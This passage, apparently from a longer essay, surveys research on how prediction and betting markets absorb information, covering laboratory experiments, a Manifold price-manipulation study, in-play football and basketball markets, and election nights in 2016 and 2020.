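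The card players worked alone, but a market price has to combine what many people know. Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, tested whether it can. The value of an asset depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, was drawn at random. If the state was Y, some traders learned that it was not X and the others that it was not Z. No trader knew the state, but their combined information was enough to identify it.

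When the asset paid every trader the same amount, prices came close to the value implied by the traders' combined information. When it paid different traders different amounts, prices reflected very little of that information, perhaps because a high bid could come from a trader with good news or from one with a larger payout. When three contracts, each paying in only one state, replaced the single asset, prices again reflected the combined information, even though payouts still differed between traders. An exchange that lists a separate contract for each candidate uses this arrangement.

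The result has not held up well. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues, in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, repeated the experiment and failed to reproduce the result. Their evidence favoured the view that prices reflect what traders know separately rather than what they know together. They did find reliable aggregation after changing the design, and concluded that aggregation is fragile. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists eight other single-asset experiments that reported substantial mispricing.

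Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, estimated how much of traders' information reached the price in a large number of experimental markets where they knew exactly how much information each trader held. Prices reflected almost all the information that every trader had, but less than 50% of the information that only some traders had.

For an election count, this suggests that prices should absorb the published totals almost fully but reflect much less of what a local official knows about the uncounted ballots. But anyone can work out what a laboratory signal means, whereas a county's total means little without a comparison with earlier elections. The skill to interpret a public total is therefore closer to private information. Prices could respond to the total within seconds and still miss much of what the best analysts infer from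 it.

Public information can also influence prices too much. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) released a public signal in a laboratory market where traders could also acquire their own information. Traders then wanted less private information, and prices reflected the public signal too strongly and became less informative. The researchers attribute this overweighting mainly to strategic pricing. A trader who expects others to follow the public signal has a reason to follow it too. Traders who watch the same televised running total may behave the same way, especially if they plan to sell before the count ends.

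Most of these experiments give traders all their information at once. *Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) came closer to resolution day by releasing it in steps. Eight people traded an asset over nine periods, and a new signal arrived after each of the first eight. In one version everyone saw each signal, and in another only one trader did. Shachat and Srinivasan found that prices did not aggregate the private signals at all. Prices settled at customary levels unrelated to the asset's value, and they were not especially volatile. A calm price during a slow count is therefore weak evidence that traders have agreed on the right answer.

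Experience seems to help prices reflect what traders know. Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025), in *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, divided informed traders between two markets and let uninformed intermediaries trade in both, much as some traders link Kalshi and Polymarket. Prices came to reflect the information, but participants needed more practice when the intermediaries faced less competition. Laboratory traders can get that practice by repeating the same market many times in an afternoon, while people who trade on a national election wait years for the next one.

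### Prices pushed without news

These experiments all study how information gets into prices. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, instead studied how traders correct errors in prices. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they selected 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site, and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. In the first group they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 points, in the second they bought "no" until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. Their trades were not based on news, so any lasting difference between the groups was an error that other traders had not corrected.

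The pushes opened a 10-point gap between the "yes" and "no" groups. Other traders closed a quarter of it in the first week, leaving 7.5 points, but it was still 6.9 points after 30 days. After 60 days, the gap was 5.9 points in the markets that had not yet resolved.

Recovery was faster in busier markets:

| Feature of the market | Share of the push gone after a week, with the feature | Without it |
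|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the first difference is significant at the 5% level. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, 63% of the push remained after a week.

Careful traders could also have left these errors in place. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with an automated market maker and 11 traders who dislike risk and have limited money. The traders ignored the price when forming their beliefs, but they reversed only 40% of a push because a full correction would have required larger bets than they wanted to make. With 61 traders, they reversed 82%. If traders instead take the price as their best estimate, a push never reverses. This may be why a second forecast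 on Metaculus seems to help, since it gives traders something besides the price to base their estimates on.

The drift test can detect an error only if the price reverses soon enough to be seen, and these results show that the reversal can be too slow. On Manifold, the error was known to be 5 points, and three-quarters of it remained a week later. A researcher who checked an hour after the push would have found almost no reversal and might have concluded that the price was correct. In thin markets, the absence of a reversal is therefore poor evidence against overreaction.

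These were slow markets, however. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions due to close within 30 days and those where a 5-point push would have cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2. The average market had 27 traders at the time of the push. On resolution day, people have a reason to look at the price, and it eventually moves to 0 or 1 with the outcome, regardless of earlier trades. Artificial intelligence was the largest single topic in the sample, with 103 markets, so the slow recovery is most relevant to AI questions in ordinary weeks.

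A smaller follow-up used 110 Manifold markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. Pushing some prices up 4 points and others down 4 points opened an 8-point gap between the two groups, which shrank to 5.9 points after a day and 4.6 after six days. Prices appeared to recover faster than in the larger experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with recent trading, the two experiments gave similar results.

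Rasooly and Rozzi point out that a 4-point push might last longer on a large exchange, because reversing it would take more money and other traders might assume that such an expensive bet came from someone with information. An older racetrack experiment suggests that prices recover much faster when the result is near. Colin Camerer, who reported the experiment in 1998, placed large bets on randomly chosen horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, before the race. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. The cancelled bets may also help explain the faster recovery. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest another reason, which is that racetrack bettors see many similar races and so probably agree more closely on what the odds should be.

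## Sports markets during play

The Manifold experimenters knew the size of each error because they had created it. Nobody controls the news in a sports market, but researchers have a record of it that is almost as useful. Official feeds log every goal and basket, which hardly anyone knows about beforehand and most traders see on television soon afterwards. The contract pays out a couple of hours later, and a league plays hundreds of matches a year. Researchers have nevertheless disagreed about whether prices move far enough after a goal.

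### Prices after a goal

*Testing the Efficiency of Markets in the 2002 World Cup* (Gil and Levitt, 2007), one of the first studies of markets during play, used 50 football matches on Intrade, an online exchange with an order book. Gil and Levitt averaged prices minute by minute for the 15 minutes before and after each goal. The scoring team's average price was flat before the goal and rose by 20 to 30 points when the team scored. It was higher still 10 to 15 minutes later, which suggested that traders had underreacted.

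Trading was thin. The average contract traded 63 times in its life, and nobody traded in about two-thirds of the minutes of play. The researchers also had to match trades recorded in Greenwich Mean Time with goals recorded by the match clock, and their two assistants sometimes disagreed by a minute or two. If some trades counted as coming after a goal actually came before it, the average price just after the goal is too low, and a sudden jump looks like a gradual rise. The exchange's informal market makers suffered about 30% of their losses in the minute of a goal and the minute before it. Losses before a goal suggest that the clocks disagreed or that some traders learned of goals early.

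Simple pricing errors did not last long, even in this market. Each match had three contracts, one for each team and one for a draw, and exactly one would pay. Anyone who could buy all three for less than the guaranteed payout, or sell all three for more, was certain to profit. Spotting such a chance only required adding three prices, which is much easier than judging how much a goal should move them. Gil and Levitt found 73 of these opportunities, which lasted less than 15 seconds on average and were worth under $800 in total.

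### Why a correct price can rise after a goal

A rising price after a goal can be correct. Choi and Hui (2012), in *The Role of Surprise*, give the example of two teams that normally score 1.0 and 0.7 goals a match. The stronger team leads 1–0 after 30 minutes. They assume that each team's remaining goals follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model of rare events, with

expected remaining goals = normal rate × share of the match left.

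The leader wins unless its opponents outscore it over the rest of the game, and its chance of winning works out at 78%. If neither team scores in the next 15 minutes, the same formula gives 80%, and after another 15 scoreless minutes it gives 84%. The leader's price should therefore rise while neither team scores.

After a team takes the lead, its price climbs as time passes without another goal, but falls sharply if the opponents equalise. If prices are correct, the climbs and falls offset each other, and the average over all matches doesn't drift. A researcher who drops matches with a second goal keeps the climbs and discards the falls. Gil and Levitt kept later goals in their sample, but they left out minutes without trades and gave more weight to busy ones, so the climbs and falls in their average may not have balanced.

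In *Information and Efficiency*, Reade and Croxson (2013) separated the effect of a goal from the effect of match time passing by studying goals scored just before half-time. The market stays open during the break, but no match time passes, so a correct price should jump after the goal and then stay where it is. Betfair prices followed this pattern, and Reade and Croxson concluded that they adjusted swiftly and fully.

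Only 53 matches had a suitable goal. A price that jumped to the wrong level and stayed there would also have passed this test, and many of the pushed prices on Manifold did stay wrong for weeks. Comparing the half-time prices with the final results would reveal a large error of this kind, but with 53 matches the typical random error in the average result can reach 7 points.

### Expected goals and surprising ones

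Choi and Hui compared prices with final results in 2,017 matches, played between 2006 and 2011 in the World Cup, the Champions League and the main European leagues. This comparison is safe from the problem of the match clock, since a correct price equals the chance of winning at whatever moment the researcher reads it. They looked only at the first goal. They measured surprise, s, by taking the conceding team's chance of winning one minute before the goal and subtracting the scoring team's chance. If a 60% favourite scores against a 20% underdog, s is −0.4. Two minutes after the goal, they estimated

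log-odds of winning = log-odds implied by the price + 0.157 − 0.385 × s,

where the log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). If prices were correct, both fitted numbers would be zero. When the 60% favourite scores and its price goes to 70 cents, the equation puts its real chance at 76%, so the price has underreacted. When a heavy underdog scores, with s at 0.6, and its price goes to 45 cents, the real chance is 43%. The change from underreaction to overreaction comes at s = 0.41.

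The underreaction to expected goals is well supported. The overreaction to surprising goals is small, and in a simple count of wins after such goals it was indistinguishable from chance. Choi and Hui confirmed both patterns with a more detailed model that follows prices second by second, but the crossing point between underreaction and overreaction moved to 0.56. They estimated that the errors shrank by about 40% a minute, with only a tenth left after five minutes.

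Angelini and colleagues obtained nearly the opposite result from 1,004 Premier League matches played between 2009 and 2014, also on Betfair. They allowed the error to depend on when the first goal came. For a home team that scored first, the fitted error twenty seconds later was

result − price = −0.017 + 0.0011t − 0.0000015t² − 0.178p,

where t counts ten-second intervals since kick-off and p is the team's price before the match. When a 70% favourite scores in the tenth minute, the equation makes the new price about 8 points too high. When a 25% underdog scores in the 75th, it makes the price about 13 points too low. The pattern was similar when the away team scored first. The contract on the team that conceded showed no detectable error in either case.

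Accounting for the time of the goal removes part of the conflict. The average first goal in Choi and Hui's matches came after 36 minutes. By the second equation, a 70% home favourite that scores then is priced about 3 points too low, which matches Choi and Hui's finding that markets underreact to expected goals. The conflict remains for underdogs. A 25% home underdog that scores in the 36th minute is priced 11 points too low by the second equation, but only about 2 points too low by the first.

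Some of those 11 points may have nothing to do with the goal. Angelini and colleagues found that underdogs were already underpriced before kick-off. Before commission, betting on every home team priced below about 24 cents would have returned 40%, and betting on every away team priced below 14 cents, 56%. If a price starts too low and rises by the right amount after a goal, it is still too low. The researchers also found that the error grew when an underdog scored late, so the goal probably explains some of it.

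These returns are very high for a busy market, and they depend on a small number of winning bets. When the researchers tried the same rule on the 2019/20 season, it returned 52%, but only 31 of the 175 bets won. Each additional winner raised the return by about 5 percentage points.

### Shots that hit the post

Gauriot and Page (2020), in *How Market Prices React to Information*, studied shots that hit a goalpost, because whether such a shot goes in or bounces out is nearly random. This removed most of the differences between teams that score and teams that do not, and between the moments when goals are and are not scored. They matched the shots with Betfair prices from 7,703 matches in the top English, French, German, Italian and Spanish leagues. Of 5,176 shots that hit the post, 970 went in.

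For each shot, they took the first price afterwards and calculated

return = outcome − price,

where the outcome is 1 if the shooting team won and 0 otherwise. They then compared the returns after goals with those after shots taken from almost the same spot, on average 54 centimetres away, that bounced out. If traders already priced favourites too low at that stage of a match, the error affects both groups and cancels out.

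The average return was 1.1 points higher after a goal than after a near miss, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5 to 3.1. A positive difference means underreaction, but the interval includes zero, so traders may have underreacted very slightly or not at all. Without the comparison with near misses, several match situations appeared to show significant underreaction. Most of these effects vanished once the researchers allowed for errors that were there before the shot.

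These matches also cast doubt on the large returns from backing underdogs. Across all the matches, underdogs were slightly overpriced, and a bettor could have earned at most about 1.1% per bet from the bias.

The main exception to efficient pricing came when a goal broke a tie in the last 15 minutes. The scoring team's price was then 17 points too low at the first trade. Gauriot and Page ran 132 such tests on different situations, so chance alone should have produced some striking results, but this one remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. It rests on 296 shots, and only about a fifth of the shots that hit the post at that stage of a match went in. Most of the error disappeared quickly, though some remained five minutes later. The published version, Gauriot and Page (2026), also reports mostly efficient prices, with a brief underreaction to major news.

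Gauriot and Page suspect that traders run out of money. *Price Reaction to Information with Heterogeneous Beliefs and Wealth Effects* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) shows that prices underreact when traders disagree and can each invest only a limited amount. For example, if traders' estimates of a team's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each trader spends the same budget on the side they think is underpriced, the price settles at 50 cents. Suppose news then arrives that is three times as likely if the team wins, and every trader updates correctly. The price should rise to 75 cents. But at that price, the optimistic half of the traders can afford only a third as many contracts as the pessimistic half can afford on the other side, at 25 cents each. Demand for the two sides is equal at 63 cents, so the price moves only about half as far as it should.

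Prices may underreact to a late winning goal because it changes the correct price a lot when many people have already bet as much as they planned to. After such goals, traders exchanged an average of £86,000 more than after near misses, compared with £17,000 more for a typical goal. These figures are consistent with that explanation, but trades wrongly recorded as coming after the goal would also look like underreaction, and would distort the average most when the price had to move furthest.

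### Suspensions and broadcast delays

Someone in the stadium sees a goal several seconds before most television viewers, and people watching an internet stream may see it even later. To stop the fastest traders from accepting offers at the old price, Betfair suspends the market after a goal, a penalty award or a red card, and cancels all unfilled offers. If the suspension comes too late, it can also void bets that traders placed unfairly. Between such events, it holds each in-play bet for a few seconds before accepting it, which gives other traders time to withdraw their existing offers.

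Angelini and colleagues report that the suspension after a goal usually lasts a few seconds, while Choi and Hui put it at around two minutes. Either way, traders have some time to think before the new price appears. Football prices on Betfair therefore show how well traders value a goal after a pause, which is easier than keeping up with news in a market that never stops.

Basketball is hard to trade on Kalshi during play because the score changes dozens of times in every game while the market stays open. A delay of a few seconds can therefore greatly affect a researcher's minute-by-minute comparison of prices with the official record.

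### Basketball, minute by minute

Angelini and De Angelis's minute-by-minute Kalshi data cover 1,438 professional basketball games from April 2025 to May 2026, with one contract for each team. Pregame prices were close to calibrated and became slightly more accurate over the final 24 hours before tip-off. During play, a three-point shot raised the scoring team's price by 3.7 points on average within the minute, and taking the lead raised it by 4.5.

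The size of the moves was another matter. The updating regression gave a slope of 0.64, so when the benchmark probability rose by 10 points in a minute, the price rose by only 6.4. The price then drifted in the direction of the missing 3.6 points, as the researchers found when they measured how much of the gap it later closed:

| Minutes after the news | Share of the gap closed | Share closed, net of later benchmark changes |
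|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

In the example, the price rises another 0.7 points in five minutes and 0.9 in fifteen. Angelini and De Angelis emphasise the larger figures in the last column, but brief errors in the benchmark inflate them and could produce a figure of 0.5 on their own. The middle column, where the price closes less than a quarter of the gap, is more reliable evidence of drift.

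The response was incomplete in every quarter. The slope was 0.64 in the first quarter, 0.66 in the second and 0.67 in the third. In the last five minutes of games with a margin of five points or less, it fell to 0.51.

Angelini and De Angelis also asked whether traders respond differently to vivid plays, such as three-point shots, lead changes and long scoring runs. In a market of average liquidity, these plays left smaller gaps than ordinary ones. A lead change reduced the gap by 0.6 points in such a market, but by less than 0.2 in a market one standard deviation thinner. By their combined measure, vivid plays left larger gaps than ordinary ones only in markets almost two standard deviations thinner than average. These effects are fractions of a point, but they are evidence against the theory that traders overreact to vivid events. On Kalshi, people seem to notice vivid news promptly, and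 in a thin market there may be too few offers for the price to adjust.

### Could a correct price produce a slope of 0.64?

To explain the low slope on their own, random errors in the benchmark would have to account for 36% of the variance of its one-minute changes. That is a large share, but ignoring which team has the ball could produce large errors, and Angelini and De Angelis do not list possession among the benchmark's inputs. They do list the score, the time left, recent scoring, home advantage and the pre-game price.

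A professional basketball team scores a little over one point per possession on average, so a two-point basket is only about one point better than expected, and a miss is about one point worse. A benchmark based on the score alone moves too far after the basket and barely moves after the miss. Compared with that benchmark, traders who correctly account for possession will appear to underreact to baskets. The two teams' possessions balance out over a longer period, but a minute of real time contains only one or two possessions.

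Kalshi traders seem to take account of possession. An opponent's turnover raised a team's price by 1 point, holding made baskets and lead changes constant. Angelini and De Angelis tried alternative benchmarks and found similar slopes, but those benchmarks added or removed information other than possession, so they don't settle the question. Possession is also worth most at the end of a close game, where the measured slope was lowest.

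Benchmark errors alone cannot explain the drift in the middle column, because a correct price would not later move towards a mistaken benchmark. A delay can. Suppose traders always respond correctly but see each play d seconds after the official record shows it. If news arrives evenly, the slope of a one-minute regression is

slope = 1 − d/60,

since the price has not yet responded to the last d seconds. A slope of 0.64 requires a delay of 22 seconds, which is possible for people watching a stream but long for a market where professional firms have fast data. A pure delay would also make the price close half of the measured gap within the next minute, and the actual figure was 0.15.

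A combination of these effects fits the data better. Suppose prices trail the official record by about 7 seconds, momentary errors make up 27% of the variance of benchmark changes, and prices also respond to a modest amount of news missing from the benchmark. Even if traders make no mistakes, a simplified calculation then gives a slope of 0.64 and one-minute drift figures of 0.15 and 0.38, exactly as in the data.

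The same assumptions cannot explain why the drift continues. A 7-second delay should have no effect after the first minute, yet both measures rise by about 0.1 between the first minute and the fifteenth. Some of the underreaction is therefore probably real, but in the example of a 10-point change in the benchmark, this later drift is only 0.3 or 0.4 points. The slope of 0.64 is better read as a lower limit on how fully traders responded than as a measure of their mistakes.

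### Why predictable drift need not be profitable

A trader who knew about the drift could buy after good news and sell five minutes later. Angelini and De Angelis tested this rule and found that it gained 0.39 cents per contract when measured from midpoint to midpoint, but lost 1.2 cents after paying the spread. Limiting trades to those after gaps of at least 2 points raised the midpoint gain to 0.87 cents and reduced the loss after the spread to 0.92 cents. When they also excluded wide spreads and stale quotes, the rule still lost 0.36 cents.

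Those losses don't include Kalshi's fees. At the 0.07 rate in its older fee schedule, buying and then selling at around 50 cents costs another 3.5 cents per contract. Drift of less than a cent can therefore persist even if every professional trader knows about it. Someone who already wants to buy can still benefit from knowing about the drift, because buying now is slightly cheaper than in five minutes.

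Two studies reported profits from betting after football goals, but their methods make the results less convincing. Gil and Levitt's strategy of buying one to three minutes after a goal and selling about 12 minutes later returned 4%, or 2.4% after fees. They calculated this from prices at which other people had traded, without subtracting a spread that was typically 3 or 4 points. Choi and Hui's rule was to bet on the scoring team after an expected or mildly surprising goal and against it after a very surprising one. Two minutes after the goal, the rule earned 2.8% after commission, but by six minutes the profit was indistinguishable from zero. They tested the rule on the same matches that had suggested it, which usually makes a strategy look more profitable than it is.

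Angelini and colleagues report much larger in-play returns, at 35% for home teams and 70% for away teams twenty seconds after the goal. By five minutes, these had fallen to 12% and 25%. The researchers again used the same matches to find the errors and to bet on them, though they report similar results for 100 matches they had held back. All these figures are before commission.

### Why football and basketball give different answers

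Goals at the World Cup moved prices by 20 to 30 points. If goals in Gauriot and Page's matches did the same, the basketball slope of 0.64 would have left prices 11 to 17 points short of a full response. The average shortfall was about 1 point, and the confidence interval excludes shortfalls much larger than 3 points. Traders on Betfair therefore responded to the average goal more fully than we would expect from the basketball slope.

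Intrade probably looked slower than Betfair because it was less liquid. Bettors on Betfair traded an average of £1.8 million on each match that Gauriot and Page studied. Liquidity explains little of the basketball result, since the slope was still only 0.66 in the half of the Kalshi data with the narrowest spreads.

The pause after a goal and the way researchers measure the response seem more important. On Betfair, traders set a new price after trading has stopped and the old offers have gone, while the basketball study includes prices from seconds after a basket. The goalpost study also compares prices with actual results, so it doesn't need a model of what each goal was worth, whereas the slope in the basketball study depends on such a model at every minute.

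The sport may also matter. Augenblick and colleagues applied one method to several sports on Betfair, and in their earlier analysis the response to busier stretches of play was weakest in basketball. They also found too much price movement early in games, whereas Angelini and De Angelis found underreaction from the first quarter on. Measurement error could explain both results because it biases the movement test towards overreaction and the updating regression towards underreaction.

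The studies' findings are more consistent for the end of a game. Betfair prices generally moved too little late in games, the basketball slope was lowest in the last minutes of close games, and the largest error in the goalpost study followed late winning goals. Missing information about possession could explain the low basketball slope, but not the other two results. Such errors fade within minutes, but a match is almost over five minutes after an 85th-minute winning goal.

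## Election nights

A running vote total, unlike the score in a match, depends on which ballots officials count first. Traders therefore have to judge both how the remaining votes will lean and whether the votes already counted differ from expectations.

### Why a partial count misleads

Suppose 60% of the voters in a two-candidate race go to a polling station, where they split 58 to 42 for candidate A. The other 40% vote by mail and split 30 to 70. If officials count the polling-station votes first, A leads by 16 points with most of the votes in. The final result is

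A's share = 0.6 × 58% + 0.4 × 30% = 46.8%,

so A loses by 6.4 points. If officials count the mail first, B starts with a 40-point lead that shrinks all night, and the result is the same.

If A leads 58 to 42 with 60% of the votes counted, A has 34.8% of all the votes and needs another 15.2 points from the remaining 40%, which are mail ballots. That is 38% of the mail vote. The contract therefore depends on whether A can win that share, which a trader can't tell from the 16-point lead alone.

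The first batch can still provide new information. Suppose forecasters had expected A to win 55% of the polling-station vote and 30% of the mail vote, or 45% overall. A's 58% in the first batch is 3 points above the polling-station forecast. If the mail forecast was also 3 points too low, A will win 33% of the mail vote and finish with 48% overall, which is better than expected but still likely to lose.

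Suppose the forecast is typically off by 3 points for all voters alike, and the mail vote can differ by another 5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, A's chance of winning rises from 8% before the count to 16% after the first batch, so the correct price rises from 8 cents to 16. A trader who assumed that A's early lead would hold might have paid 90 cents.

Election-night models repeat this calculation for every county. They need an estimate of how many ballots of each kind are left, and an assumption about how much a surprise in one place should change the forecasts for others. If A's 3 extra points reflect something peculiar to polling-station voters, the mail forecast should stay at 30%, and A is further from winning. Two competent modellers can therefore disagree about the correct price given the same count.

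### Two nights in 2016

When the United Kingdom voted on leaving the European Union in June 2016, 382 areas counted their votes separately and declared their results through the night. Gamblers heavily favoured "remain" beforehand, according to Bloomberg's article on the 2020 election, *Uninformed Gamblers Fooled Global Markets With Big Bets on Trump*. In *The behaviour of betting and currency markets on the night of the EU referendum*, Tom Auld and Oliver Linton (2019) built a model that started with an expected result for each area and used Bayes' rule to revise the national forecast after each declaration. They used the model's probabilities as a benchmark for Betfair's prices and the pound throughout the night.

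The exchange rate reflected the probability of a "leave" win because traders expected the pound to fall if that happened. For example, if they expected the pound to be worth $1.50 after a vote to remain and $1.35 after a vote to leave, a price of $1.41 would imply a 60% chance that "leave" would win. Auld and Linton found that both markets responded too slowly to the declared results, though Betfair's prices reflected the outcome about an hour before the exchange rate did.

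Judging the markets slow by Auld and Linton's model assumes that the model is right, and they built it after the event. The gap between the two markets is stronger evidence, because two different probabilities for the same event cannot both be correct. Suppose Betfair implies a 90% chance of leaving while the pound still implies 60%. A trader can sell one pound at $1.41 and spend 1.5 cents on 0.15 of a "remain" contract at 10 cents. If "leave" wins, the trader gains 6 cents on the pound and loses the 1.5 cents. If "remain" wins, the trader loses 9 cents on the pound and gains 13.5 cents on the contract. The profit is 4.5 cents either way, provided the pound moves to the level expected for that result.

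In the American presidential election that November, prices again favoured the losing side at first. They began to shift from Hillary Clinton to Donald Trump about 110 minutes before major news organisations acknowledged that Clinton might be in trouble. That lead does not show that prices moved as fast or as far as the count warranted, though it is often taken as a victory for betting markets. Journalists have good reasons to be slow, since a false alarm harms them more than a late one. In the referendum, Betfair was well ahead of the currency market but still behind the model.

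Both nights rewarded people who trusted surprising early results over the polls. Many traders remembered this four years later.

### The American night of 2020

In the 2020 election, held during the pandemic, 64 million of the 154.8 million Americans who voted (41%) did so by mail, according to Singh (2022), in *Evidence of Prediction Market Inefficiency From PredictIt's 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Markets*. That share is close to the one in the imaginary race. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote by mail, and states counted mail ballots at different times. North Carolina began processing them weeks before the election, while Pennsylvania waited until election day. Large, mostly Democratic cities also took longer to count than small rural counties. For weeks, commentators on Fox News and elsewhere had warned of a "red mirage", in which Trump might lead early in states he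 would eventually lose.

Joe Biden started as the favourite, with bookmakers giving him a 65% chance the day before the election, according to Mashayekhi's *Betting markets called the presidential election more accurately than polls* (2020). *Minute-by-Minute* (DeHaven, Firestone and Webster, 2024) used PredictIt prices for every minute of the night, while Singh recorded PredictIt's prices just before midnight each day. Bloomberg followed Betfair. The Los Angeles Times' *Biden-Trump election has been a roller-coaster ride for bettors* reported the bookmakers' low point.

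| Eastern time | Biden's chance | Venue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | 65% | Bookmakers |
| 3 November, 6 p.m. | Close to 70% | PredictIt |
| Soon after 10 p.m. | 50% | Betfair |
| About an hour later | 21% | Betfair |
| 11.59 p.m. | 42% | PredictIt |
| After midnight | 22% | Bookmakers |
| 4 November, 9.20 a.m. | 79% | Betfair |
| 11.59 p.m. | 87% | PredictIt |

Biden's implied chance of winning began to fall when Trump pulled ahead in Florida, and kept falling as early totals from Georgia, Michigan and Wisconsin also favoured Trump. It recovered overnight as the large cities reported their votes. By morning, bookmakers' odds implied about a 75% chance of a Biden win.

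Prices differed between markets that night. Around midnight, Biden's implied chance of winning was 42% on one market and close to 20% on others. PredictIt's site crashed for part of the evening, and its $850 position limit kept traders from bringing its prices into line with Betfair's.

For the readings 65, 22 and 75, followed by 100 when Biden won, the movement test gives a sum of 0.53. The expected sum is 0.23, so the movement ratio is about 2.3.

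Such a night is not strong evidence of overreaction, because correct prices would produce one fairly often. If prices are correct, a candidate who starts at 35%, as Trump did, has up to a 45% chance (35/78) of reaching 78%. Candidates who reach 78% still lose 22% of the time, so up to one in ten who start at 35% would reach 78% and then lose. The sum of 0.53 is also well below Augenblick and Rabin's approximate cutoff of 1.31 for a single even contest.

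The choice of readings matters even more. The test assumes that a researcher fixes the times in advance, but the 22% was included only because it was the low point. Singh's prices, taken at the same minute each day, put Biden at 61 cents on 2 November, 42 on the 3rd and 87 on the 4th, for a movement ratio of only 1.1. Daily readings are too infrequent to catch a three-hour mistake, so this ratio doesn't show that the traders made none.

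### Red mirage or polling error

Singh argues that traders were misled by the mirage. On this account, the only thing about the race that changed between 6 p.m. and midnight was which ballots officials had counted, and everyone could have known which ballots they would count first. Bloomberg is harsher and says the gamblers "didn't know what they were doing".

On election night in 2020, Fox News called Arizona for Biden at 11.20 p.m., which opened a route to victory without Pennsylvania, but Trump was still the favourite on PredictIt at 11.59. Gill Alexander, a sports-betting broadcaster quoted in the Los Angeles Times, thought people remembered 2016 and rushed to bet on a repeat as soon as Florida turned towards Trump. Pete Watt of Oddschecker, a site that compares bookmakers' odds, blamed "panicked bettors" who wanted to reduce their potential losses. When traders who have bet heavily on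 Biden bet on Trump to limit their losses, they push Trump's rising price up further, regardless of the vote count.

DeHaven and colleagues attribute the price swing to the order in which states reported and to a large polling error that the count exposed. Polls in the last three weeks had overstated the Democrats' margin by 4.2 points on average, compared with a historical average of 1.3. Anyone who noticed this during the evening had good reason to lower their estimate of Biden's chances. Florida was one of the better places to notice it. The state processes mail ballots before election day and publishes those results early, so the counting order did not produce Trump's lead there.

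PredictIt's contract on the Senate helps to separate the two explanations. The Democrats' chance of winning control started the night at about 70% and was down to about 20% by the end of the next day. They did win the Senate, but only after two runoffs in Georgia in January. If a misleading early count had been the only problem, the price should have recovered along with Biden's when the cities reported. The polling error was real and lasting, so part of the fall in Biden's price was justified.

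How large a part is harder to say, but the odds before the vote set a rough limit. Bookmakers already gave Trump a 62% chance of winning Florida, so his victory there was not a great surprise. If he would have won Florida in every case where he won the presidency, then

chance of the presidency, given Florida = 35% / 62% = 56%.

That is the most he could gain just from winning the state. It would have left Biden at 44% or higher, far above 22%.

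Traders also saw Trump's margin, which could justify a further fall. Polls had put Biden about a point ahead in Florida, and Trump won by more than 3. But much of his gain came from Miami-Dade County, where Cuban American voters moved sharply towards him, and Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have few such voters. As with candidate A's 3 extra points, the size of the justified fall depends on how much of the local surprise applies elsewhere. A fall to around 40% seems easy to defend. A fall to 22% required traders to apply most of Florida's surprise to very different states, or to treat the early totals from those states as representative, and some of the fall was probably overreaction.

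No independent live estimate exists to settle the matter. The New York Times published a live national forecast in 2016 but covered only Florida, Georgia and North Carolina in 2020, because those states' data let it tell different kinds of ballots apart. The states that decided the election lacked the information needed for a good benchmark.

### Were the traders unusually uninformed?

Bloomberg points to low liquidity and casual bettors, many of them in Britain and Australia. But people bet about $172 million on the election on Betfair in the 24 hours from 7 p.m., dozens of times what they bet on the typical football match in Gauriot and Page's data. The market was not thin compared with those matches, where prices adjusted well to most goals. However, bettors had never seen an election with this many mail-in ballots, whereas football bettors have seen hundreds of goals.

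Professional investors made the same bet. Futures on the S&P 500 rose more than 3% in just over half an hour as Trump's chances improved, and the Mexican peso fell 4%. DeHaven and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between Biden's price on PredictIt and the value of other major currencies against the dollar. This agreement is only weak evidence that a large move was reasonable, because some of these investors were following Betfair instead of judging the count for themselves. Liz Ann Sonders, the chief investment strategist at Charles Schwab, said that the market's focus moved to Betfair after PredictIt crashed.

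Bloomberg also suggests looking at the number of bets instead of the amount of money. In the referendum, most of the money was on "remain" but most individual bets were on "leave", so counting bets would have given the right answer. The same rule would have failed in 2020. Watt told the Los Angeles Times that many more people bet on Trump, while the bets on Biden were much larger.

### Prices and media calls

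Biden's price on Betfair reached 79% three days before the main American news organisations declared him the winner on 7 November. This does not show that the market was three days faster, because Trump's price had also reached 79% about ten hours before Biden's, and no major network had called the election for him.

A market price estimates a candidate's chance of winning, so a contract priced at 79 cents should lose about one time in five. A decision desk calls a race only when it is practically certain of the winner, and American networks commonly require about 99.5% confidence. To compare the two fairly, a researcher would have to find when the contract first reached 99.5 cents and how often contracts that reach that price go on to lose. This is difficult because traders rarely pay 99.5 cents for a contract that may lock up their money for weeks.

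When election results all point the same way, prices give viewers an early answer. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump's price on Kalshi rose from 57% at the start of election day in 2024 to 95% early the next morning, when networks had called North Carolina and Georgia for him but other states were still counting. PredictIt and Interactive Brokers' market showed 94% and 97%. These prices were quick and right, but Trump's rising price on election night in 2020 could have seemed so too until the early hours, and he lost that election.

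### Brazil's runoff of October 2026

Brazilians vote on electronic machines on a single day, so there is no separate mail vote to count, but a partial count can still favor one candidate depending on which regions have reported. In the 2022 runoff, Jair Bolsonaro led until about two-thirds of the votes had been counted, when Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva overtook him.

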